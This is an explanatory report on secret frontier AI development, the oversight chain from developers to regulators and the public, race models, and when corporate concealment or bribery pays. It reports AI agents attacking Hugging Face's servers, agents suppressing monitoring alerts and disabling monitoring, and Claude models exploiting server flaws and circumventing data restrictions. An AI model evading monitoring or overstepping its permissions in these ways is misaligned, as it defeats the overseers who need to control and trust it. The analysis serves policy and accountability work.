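# Secret development of frontier AI and the incentives to evade government oversight

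## What secret development means and who is supposed to see it

Secret development of frontier AI means building or using a highly capable AI model that the developer keeps hidden from rivals, the public or the government. Much of this secrecy is ordinary, since companies in every industry keep unfinished products to themselves. It became a policy issue because an AI model can be powerful and do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it. In July 2026, unreleased models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lawmakers have begun to require reports, audits and protection for employees who speak up, which gives developers duties they might prefer to avoid.

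### From training run to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term by potential danger, covering broadly trained, adaptable models that could have capabilities sufficient to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition deliberately says "could" because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, so a rule that required proof of danger would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the definition was too loose for regulators to apply and suggested using the amount of training computation as a first proxy. Legislators in several US states have since set such a threshold at 10^26 operations.

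These operations, called FLOP, are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers, and a training run is the long computation that uses them to produce a model from data. A chip that performed 10^15 FLOP every second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months. The run produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has this file can run the model, and the file is far easier to hide than the training run.

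Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that customers can use, if the developer gives them work that shapes its own research or infrastructure. The wider definition suits a discussion of oversight better, because a model sold to the public may do different work, with different permissions, inside the company.

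Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview went through these stages in early 2026. During training, Anthropic's staff saw signs that it would be unusually capable. Before allowing wide internal use, they held a 24-hour internal review, the company's first of that kind, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. They opened an early version to internal use on February 24. These dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests in more than 240 pages. Anthropic published it on April 7, six weeks after internal use began.

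The public had heard of the model by then, but only because of an accidental leak. In March a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, including draft announcements. The magazine Fortune reported the leak, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including some government organisations, so part of the state could see more of the model than the public could.

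Anthropic did not release the model to the general public on April 7. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Ordinary customers later got comparable capability through Claude Fable, a separate line of models that Anthropic built to make that capability more widely available, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains.

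What outsiders could see changed from stage to stage. During training, they had no official information. During internal use, they had a leak, followed by a short confirmation. The limited release came with a long, detailed account written by the developer itself. Only general release lets anyone with an account probe a model directly, and even then they get the version with safeguards. Developers also keep versions without safeguards, such as the "helpful only" variant of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used for some of its risk tests.

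In 2025 Stix and colleagues expected a growing number of advanced systems to stay inside the companies that built them, possibly for as long as they are in use, and acknowledged a large gap in public knowledge about how developers were using such systems at the time. That expectation looks more plausible now. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who told her that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which is also the main reason outsiders have a stake in models they cannot buy.

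### Three kinds of secrecy

Lawful trade secrecy protects what a company knows from its competitors. Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos Preview only as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. A rival would learn a lot from the details of that mix, and a customer has no general right to them. Timing can also be a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues note that details about internal models could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. Developers have some reason to worry about spies. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI engineer charged over hidden recorder*, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 after staff allegedly found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room used to discuss confidential research and dealings with government. The charge has not been tested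 in court.

Secrecy for security keeps information from people who could use it to do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions such as exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and working around restrictions on data. The report omits the names of the organisations affected, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic informed those with the strongest claim to know by briefing the White House and notifying each agency.

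Classification is the state's own form of security secrecy, in which the government decides who may see what. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, relays a US official's statement that the model found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised exercise. A researcher without clearance cannot check the statement or learn how serious the flaws were.

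Concealment means withholding or falsifying information that an overseer is entitled to have. The fullest public accusation of concealment against a frontier developer is a lawsuit that California brought on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI thwarted an investigation into incidents in which the company lost control of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The Attorney General's office had issued subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. It says OpenAI answered with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this account. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After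 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

The same fact can fall under any of these headings, depending on who asks for it. A company can treat the size of a planned training run as a trade secret and keep it from competitors, but withholding it from a regulator with a legal right to the figure is concealment. A company may also dispute whether a subpoena covers the information, and its refusal does not prove concealment until someone has settled what it had to disclose.

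A practical way to tell the motives apart is to offer developers a confidential channel to regulators. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and share the sensitive details in confidence with regulators and trusted third parties. A developer worried mainly about rivals or hackers should accept this, provided the regulator can keep a secret. But Charnock and colleagues concede that no such arrangement removes the risk that the regulator will dislike what it reads. A developer that still objects to a secure, confidential channel may be worried about that risk.

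### The chain of oversight

Information about a frontier model starts with the people who build it and has to pass through several other people before it can influence a law or an election. At each step, someone can withhold the information, or someone with a duty to pass it on can have a private reason not to.

| Who | What reaches them | Where information can stop | How a person could be corrupted |
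|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff and managers | Whatever the company's own monitoring picks up | Managers leave a model or an incident out of a report | An employee accepts a reward for silence |
| Auditor or outside evaluator | The models, records and people that the developer makes available | The agreed scope excludes the troubling part | An assessor takes money or a promised job for a clean finding |
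| Regulator | Reports, incident notices, replies to subpoenas | Officials do not ask, or do not act on the answer | An official takes a payment to overlook an omission |
| Legislature | Testimony and the regulator's summaries | Confidentiality or classification keeps details from members | A member trades a vote for a personal benefit |
| Public | Published documents, journalism, court filings, leaks | Details stay in confidential files | There is no single person to bribe |

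A failure near the top of the table does the most harm, because everyone further down depends on the information passed to them. Such a failure need not involve dishonesty. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later. The California Attorney General cites this account as evidence of poor monitoring. The Associated Press reports that the state also cites OpenAI's later admission that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A developer cannot report or conceal an incident it has not noticed, so investigators need to establish when the company learned of an incident as well as when it happened.

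Auditors see only what the developer agrees to show them. OpenAI has announced a pilot programme that opens experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems to four outside groups, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. That is a lot of access by the field's standards, but according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. Those are legitimate reasons, but an auditor who cannot see the withheld material has trouble judging whether they apply.

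This kind of access can still reveal problems the company missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had allowed the exercise, and an evaluator who relies on permission has little recourse if the developer withdraws it.

Regulators can compel companies to hand over records. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection and competition agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on AI safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would engage constructively. But officials have to know roughly what to ask for in a subpoena. After the July attack, they had a victim and a date to ask about. They would have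 neither for a model that has stayed inside a company and harmed nobody.

Information sometimes bypasses the chain. Hugging Face knew of the attack because it was the target, and the public learned of Mythos Preview through a configuration error. Employees can also go directly to a regulator or a journalist. These routes matter most when part of the chain has failed, but nobody can rely on a leak happening in time.

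### Bribery, capture and lobbying

A bribe is something of value that a person gives an official or inspector in exchange for an official act or omission. Cash is the obvious form, but a job offer or a favour to a relative also counts if it is part of such an exchange.

Lawful lobbying means trying to influence officials by permitted means, mainly argument and information, and in many countries also political donations within legal limits. A developer that tells a legislative committee that a reporting threshold is too low is lobbying, even if a higher threshold would save it a lot of money. If the developer promised a committee member a well-paid job in return for raising the threshold, that would be bribery. Cases between these two can be hard to classify, which is one reason anti-bribery law gets complicated.

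Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Bribes can cause it, but so can legal practices. For example, if an agency hires most of its experts from the developers, expects many of them to go back, and depends on the developers for test results it cannot reproduce, its staff may come to see every dispute as the industry sees it. Capture can harm smaller rivals as well as the public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large US developers are warning of AI's risks just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge, and that rules can be a convenient way to control a market. The warnings may still be sincere and correct. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check its arguments, but it is not evidence of bribery.

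### What is documented, alleged and predicted

A claim about secrecy is documented when a developer's own records, an official finding or a court judgment supports it. It is alleged when an identifiable party has made the accusation and no court or official inquiry has settled it. It is predicted when someone argues from incentives, or from experience elsewhere, that the secrecy is likely. Journalism based on unnamed insiders, like the report by Mills, falls between documented and alleged because the reporter may have excellent evidence that readers cannot inspect.

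Late disclosure is documented, meaning only that the public got an account well after the event. By Anthropic's own dates, six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the publication of its system card, though this does not show that Anthropic broke any duty. Other examples are less clear. UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*, which relays a report by the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, attributes two pieces of news to Anthropic's stock-market filing. The first is that the company postponed a training run for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, and an Anthropic spokesperson also mentioned a delay of this kind to Mills. The second is a set of "previously undisclosed" incidents in which models reached real outside systems during security tests. But Anthropic had published reports on cybersecurity incidents on July 30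 and September 9, and the filing may describe the same incidents.

California's claims against OpenAI are allegations. OpenAI could easily refute some of them if they were false, such as the claim that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Others are characterisations, such as "stonewall", that a judge may or may not accept.

Bribery by a frontier developer to hide a model is a predicted risk. A brief search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no proven or pending bribery case against such a company. This is weak evidence that no such bribery has happened, because the search was short and both parties to a successful bribe have strong reasons to keep it secret.

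## Why competition and investment reward secrecy

A developer that expects a large reward for finishing first has reason to hide its progress from rivals and its problems from anyone who could slow it down. Researchers have studied the rivalry with mathematical models of technology races, in which competitors give up safety to gain speed. These models contain no regulator, so they directly cover only what competitors know about each other.

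### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, and several later studies extend the model. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

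Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Lost profit can have the same effect as hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and defines enmity as how a firm compares a disaster with another firm's victory.

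Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

In an example with two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1.2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the same safety level, s. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The same cut adds an expected loss of ε/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(2e), which is 1 here. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and A wins by 0.5 to 0.2 without a disaster.

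If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is that capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6, since a weaker team has less to lose by taking risks. A wins again, now with a 25% chance of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, A has to defend its lead. If A chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 1.1, and B could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. That would give B a nearly 10% chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. To prevent this, A must lower its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, and it then wins with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, A could keep a safety level of 0.6, because B would gain something from letting A finish carefully.

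Public information makes close races more dangerous, but it makes a race safer when one developer is far ahead. If B's capability were 0.3, A's lead would be 1.2, and A could take full precautions if it knew this. With private information, A would not know how weak B was and would still run a 25% risk.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the probability of disaster averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

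| Setting | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information raises the danger, and complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. In 2013 they thought this condition was close to reality because nobody knew which line of research would lead to powerful AI. Developers today can test their models against those of their rivals, so the last two columns are more relevant, and which of those two is more dangerous depends on the setting. A low µ means that skipping precautions gains a lot relative to skill. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that private information is more dangerous than public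 information when µ is low and enmity is moderate.

The example also shows when a leader would want secrecy. With B close behind, A has a 75% chance of a successful project if capabilities are private and a 30% chance if they are public. With B far behind, A's chance is 75% if capabilities are private and 100% if they are public. A would therefore want to hide a narrow lead but reveal a wide one. However, teams in the model cannot choose what to reveal, and a real competitor might infer something from a rival's silence.

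There is some evidence that people behave roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous actions. The experiment was a simplified game, and its participants did not have a company's lawyers, customers or reputation to consider.

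Secrecy about precautions has a different effect from secrecy about capability, because it lets a developer cut corners on safety with less risk of losing customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that a developer ignored safety and refuse its product. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast as a careful rival. It would then take 60% of the market, where two careful developers would take 50% each. With a 10% chance of exposure, its expected share is 54%. With a 30% chance, its expected share falls to 42%, which is less than it would get by being careful, even before any legal penalty.

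### How luck changes the result

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption for a race between two states. They kept capability, safety and enmity, but made the winner partly a matter of luck. The leader's chance of winning depends on the gap between the scores and on a number, m, which they call decisiveness:

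chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap))

With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck reduces the reward for cutting corners, because a slightly higher score no longer guarantees victory. This matters most when the race is close and both sides know it, which is the situation that makes public information dangerous. As m falls and luck matters more, both states therefore become careful faster in a public race than in a private one. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated, with enmity at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6 and safer when m was below that.

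It is unclear which case fits frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and developers can predict what extra effort will produce. A larger version of a current model seems to fit that description. But the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept market leadership for long, so a slight lead has not decided the commercial race. A developer may still believe that the last stage will be decisive, and that belief determines how much risk it takes.

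Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production while keeping the real numbers secret. US planners believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy made this race worse because it let the weaker side exaggerate. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, was a public demonstration in a close race and led the US government to speed up its own satellite programme.

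Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as an example of secrecy that prevented a race. It built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a response from rivals, who did not know how far it had got. But this secrecy also involved refusing international inspections of its reactors, which is the main difficulty in using race models to defend secret AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their cases to show how the model works, and a few well-fitting examples do not test it.

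Both models also leave out the risk that nobody outside can correct a developer's mistakes, and secrecy makes that risk worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has also argued against training powerful models in secret. A secret race might be calmer in some settings, but outsiders could not tell whether it was.

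### Keeping the best model inside

A developer can withhold the model itself, not just its scores. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research give two reasons why this might benefit the developer.

One incentive for secrecy is the work that the model could do inside the company. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at a frontier developer. If a model could do their job, a company with hundreds of researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions. Faster research would lead to a better model, which would speed up research again, and the leading company would extend its lead. Stix and colleagues expect that income from selling access could then be small compared with the value of using the model internally.

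The other reason is that selling the model helps competitors, who could buy access and use it to speed up their own research. News of the model could also make rivals work harder, so a developer might stay quiet to slow the race. This motive is stronger because a model is expensive to train but cheap to use, which means a leader can serve a large market before others catch up. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $40 million, while answering a query cost a few cents.

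Stix and colleagues had little evidence that developers were already acting on these motives. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it publicly available in early 2024. OpenAI used that time to study Voice Engine's safety, which Stix and colleagues commend. These cases show that a developer can hold a finished model for a long time, but a cautious company would do the same. Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case because it says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep every earlier model internal.

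Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filing supports one half of the argument. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan. By this reading, the company says that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. So a frontier developer now tells investors that internal use is central to its future. This does not mean that Anthropic will stop selling its best models, since it can sell a model while using it for research.

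A developer cannot use the same chip for research and for serving customers at the same time. *Anthropic IPO*, in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, reports the company's warning that it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately if it fails to direct its computing power well. The more useful a model becomes for research, the more research the company gives up to answer each customer's query. That could lead a developer to release less even if it does not want to hide anything.

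### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic is the best source of figures on financial pressure, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November, and they opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, Yeni Şafak reports.

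The spending is on a similar scale. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. The company must pay at least $417 billion of that regardless of business conditions, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

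More than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. If the same share applied then, at least $4.5 billion a month came from models that new.

A month's delay to the next model would cost less than that, because customers would go on using the current one. A better estimate is the revenue lost if growth arrives a month late. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, or almost 14% a month. A one-month lag would therefore reduce monthly revenue by about 12%, or roughly $0.7 billion at the third-quarter level. The shortfall would recur every month until the company caught up. This figure is rough because Anthropic does not expect to keep growing at its recent pace and new models are not the only cause of growth.

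AI developers still have to pay for computing during a delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. If Anthropic paused training, it could still use the chips to serve customers or test models. If the chips stood idle, the bill would be more than four times the estimated loss of revenue.

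Delay also reduces a company's lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed developers' models by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. A one-month delay would use up a quarter of that lead. Shareholders might react more strongly than customers, since a 1% fall in a $2 trillion valuation amounts to $20 billion.

Anthropic could still afford to wait. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the share sale was expected to bring in about $79 billion more. Outside shareholders also can't simply order it to hurry. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a single share held through a founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most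 of the directors. The pressure to hurry comes mainly from the fear of falling behind. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. The race models contain the same tradeoff between safety and speed.

These costs give a company a strong reason to keep quiet about a problem that would delay a model's sale, though little reason to hide a model that is ready for sale. Suppressing a test result that could lead a regulator to order another month of checks may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, even to a company whose managers want their products to be safe.

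### What pushes developers to disclose

Most developers have to sell something, which limits how long they can keep models private. Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI tools and has no advertising or cloud business to support it in the meantime. Google and Meta could keep models private for longer by using their other income. Safe Superintelligence can do without customers only as long as its investors are willing to wait. Selling to even a few customers requires some disclosure, because buyers want to know what a model can do. Anthropic published a long account of Mythos Preview although it offered the model to only a few partners.

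Investors also want to see impressive results, so keeping a breakthrough secret makes it harder for a company to raise money. But failed safety tests don't help to sell shares the way benchmark scores and customer numbers do, so commercial pressure by itself leads companies to disclose good news early and bad news late.

Securities law forces companies to disclose some bad news. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file an S-1 registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's S-1 had a 93-page risk section, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In that section, the company acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In the filing, Anthropic also disclosed the training run that it had postponed for more than a month.

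Even this process starts in private. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft, and the public version appeared only in late October. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company using this procedure must publish the S-1 and all its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it begins presentations to investors. The secrecy therefore ends if the company goes ahead with the sale.

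Disclosure by one company can also expose another. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written while Anthropic's draft was still confidential, notes that SpaceX's filing revealed a reported computing contract worth $1.25 billion a month. Large training runs need suppliers and lenders, which may have their own duties to inform investors. An unlisted company can keep more to itself. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which showed $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, reached the public through the journalist Ed Zitron, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

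Securities law, however, is meant only to protect people who might lose money on shares. A dangerous capability in a model that has harmed nobody may not affect a company's finances enough to require a specific disclosure, and a safety regulator learns little from a general warning that models "may" misbehave. The law can push a company to list its risks, but it cannot stop the company from describing them in a reassuring way. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because Anthropic wants to look like a normal business.

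Staff also carry information. Researchers who change employers remember which methods worked, even if they take no documents with them. OpenAI and Anthropic are familiar with this movement of expertise, since several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. But it mostly informs other developers. A rival may learn a method from a new recruit while regulators and the public still know nothing about the model built with it.

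### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in 2026 and asked for slower development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team gains by adding precautions alone once the race reaches equilibrium. They suggested that teams could escape this equilibrium through trust, joint projects or an agreement to slow down together, and Anthropic's public position is close to this advice.

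In a September 12 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. Moran quotes his argument that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve safety. According to Mowshowitz, the filing shows that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. It will, however, accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to the company.

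Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei's promise, made on the day of the listing, to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", without bending to business or political pressure. That promise does not depend on what competitors do, so it is hard to reconcile with the position that Mowshowitz found in the filing. Investors could reasonably ask which one the company would follow if a rival refused to wait.

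Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock market despite its talk of slowing down, and its shares rose at once. This counts against the idea that a developer must hide its worries to attract money. But investors may have expected no real slowdown, since Anthropic had made most of it conditional on what its competitors did.

The postponed training run is better evidence, because Anthropic gave up time, which managers can choose to do even in a close race. However, Anthropic's stated reason was protection against theft, which a company in a race wants anyway, because a thief could hand the model to a competitor. The delay shows that Anthropic will wait to protect its lead, but it is weaker evidence that the company would wait as long for public safety alone.

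OpenAI's pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when OpenAI was already under scrutiny. Continuing as before would have hurt the company by then, so the pauses are weak evidence of how it would treat a problem that nobody outside had noticed. A developer may also prefer to keep a pause quiet, because rivals who hear of it learn that they have time to catch up. If it does announce a pause, rivals have to decide whether to believe it, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a paused developer from one that is training in secret.

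## When concealment or bribery pays

A developer that hides a problem can avoid a delay that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but if somebody finds out, the company may be fined, lose customers or see its managers go to prison. Economists have a simple way to compare these outcomes, which can be extended to show when a developer and an inspector would both gain from a bribe.

### The basic condition

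Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. For a company that cares only about its average result, concealment pays when

gain > chance of punishment × penalty

A developer that earns $65 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, might find a problem in a new model just before release. If fixing it would take a month and cost 10% of that month's revenue, the developer could avoid losing about $542 million by saying nothing.

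A fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of this company's revenue and could not deter it even if the regulator discovered every hidden problem. A fine of 3% of annual revenue is $1.95 billion, which deters the company if the chance of punishment is above about 28%. At a 20% chance, the expected fine is $390 million and the company still gains $152 million from concealment, but at a 40% chance, the expected fine is $780 million and concealment loses money.

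How well a fine deters concealment depends on the chance that the company will have to pay it. Someone has to notice the problem, the regulator has to prove that the company hid it, and the fine has to survive an appeal. If the regulator notices half of all hidden problems and wins half of those cases, the chance of punishment is only 25%, and hiding the problem can be profitable.

Delay also weakens the penalty, because the developer earns the money now and may pay the fine years later. At an interest rate of 10%, a $1.95 billion fine due in five years is equivalent to a fine of about $1.21 billion today. The chance of punishment would then have to exceed 45% to deter the developer.

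The calculation so far assumes the company keeps its $542 million even if it is caught. If the regulator also takes back the gain, concealment stops paying once the chance of being caught reaches about 22%, instead of 28%. But taking back the gain does little to deter concealment without a large fine, because a company that would only have to return its profit and pay $1 million has almost nothing to lose by trying.

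Becker's condition suggests that a regulator could save money by halving its inspections and doubling the fine, since the expected penalty would stay the same. The change would deter a cautious company more than before and a risk-seeking company less. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his theory, this means that offenders like risk. A developer that expects to lose the race unless it takes chances may behave the same way.

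### What the laws allow

Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives California's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to publish required documents, fail to report incidents or make materially false statements about compliance. Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the National Law Review. New York has the same limits. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

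| Law | Maximum fine | Time the imaginary developer needs to earn it | Chance of punishment that deters a $542 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 24 | No chance is high enough |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 24 | No chance is high enough |
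| European Union | 3% of worldwide turnover | 11 days | About 28% |

For California's fines to match the gain, a court would have to count 542 separate violations, assuming each was certain to lead to a fine. If the state had a one-in-three chance of success, the number would rise to about 1,625.

The European figure is also a maximum. A fine of a quarter of that amount would be $488 million, less than the developer gained. Even if punishment were certain, a fine would have to be at least 0.83% of turnover to deter this developer.

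State fines of this size might still matter to a company that breaks the rules through carelessness, because following the rules costs little. They are poorly suited to deterring a company that would lose a lot of money by telling the truth.

### Reputation, liability and prison

Shareholders and customers can impose much larger penalties than the states can. If the imaginary developer were worth $2 trillion, like Anthropic, and lost 1% of that value when a cover-up was discovered, concealment would stop paying once the chance of discovery reached about 3%, even if the fine were only $1 million.

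It is far from certain that shareholders would react this way. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, studied all 143 enforcement actions that US authorities brought against listed companies for bribing foreign officials between 1978 and May 2013. Companies that faced only bribery charges lost an average of 2.6% of their share value when the news came out, and almost none of this was damage to their reputation. The thirteen companies that also faced unrelated charges of financial fraud lost 33.1%, including 18.8% that Karpoff and colleagues attribute to reputation.

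The difference seems to depend on whom the company deceived. Investors who learn that a company falsified its accounts can no longer trust what it tells them. A bribe to a foreign official doesn't give them the same reason to leave. Karpoff and colleagues compare bribery in this respect to environmental violations, which mostly hurt outsiders, and contrast it with consumer fraud. A developer that hid a flaw affecting its customers' data might therefore suffer large losses. If it hid a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, customers who use the model to write software might not care much.

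Concern for reputation can even encourage concealment, because the problem itself may be embarrassing. Suppose an honest announcement would cost the developer $20 billion in share value, and later discovery would cost that $20 billion plus another $10 billion for the dishonesty. With the European fine added, hiding the problem pays unless the chance of discovery exceeds about 63%. Only the extra losses from dishonesty deter concealment, because the company would lose the first $20 billion by being honest too. Concealment therefore becomes more attractive when investors punish honest bad news more severely.

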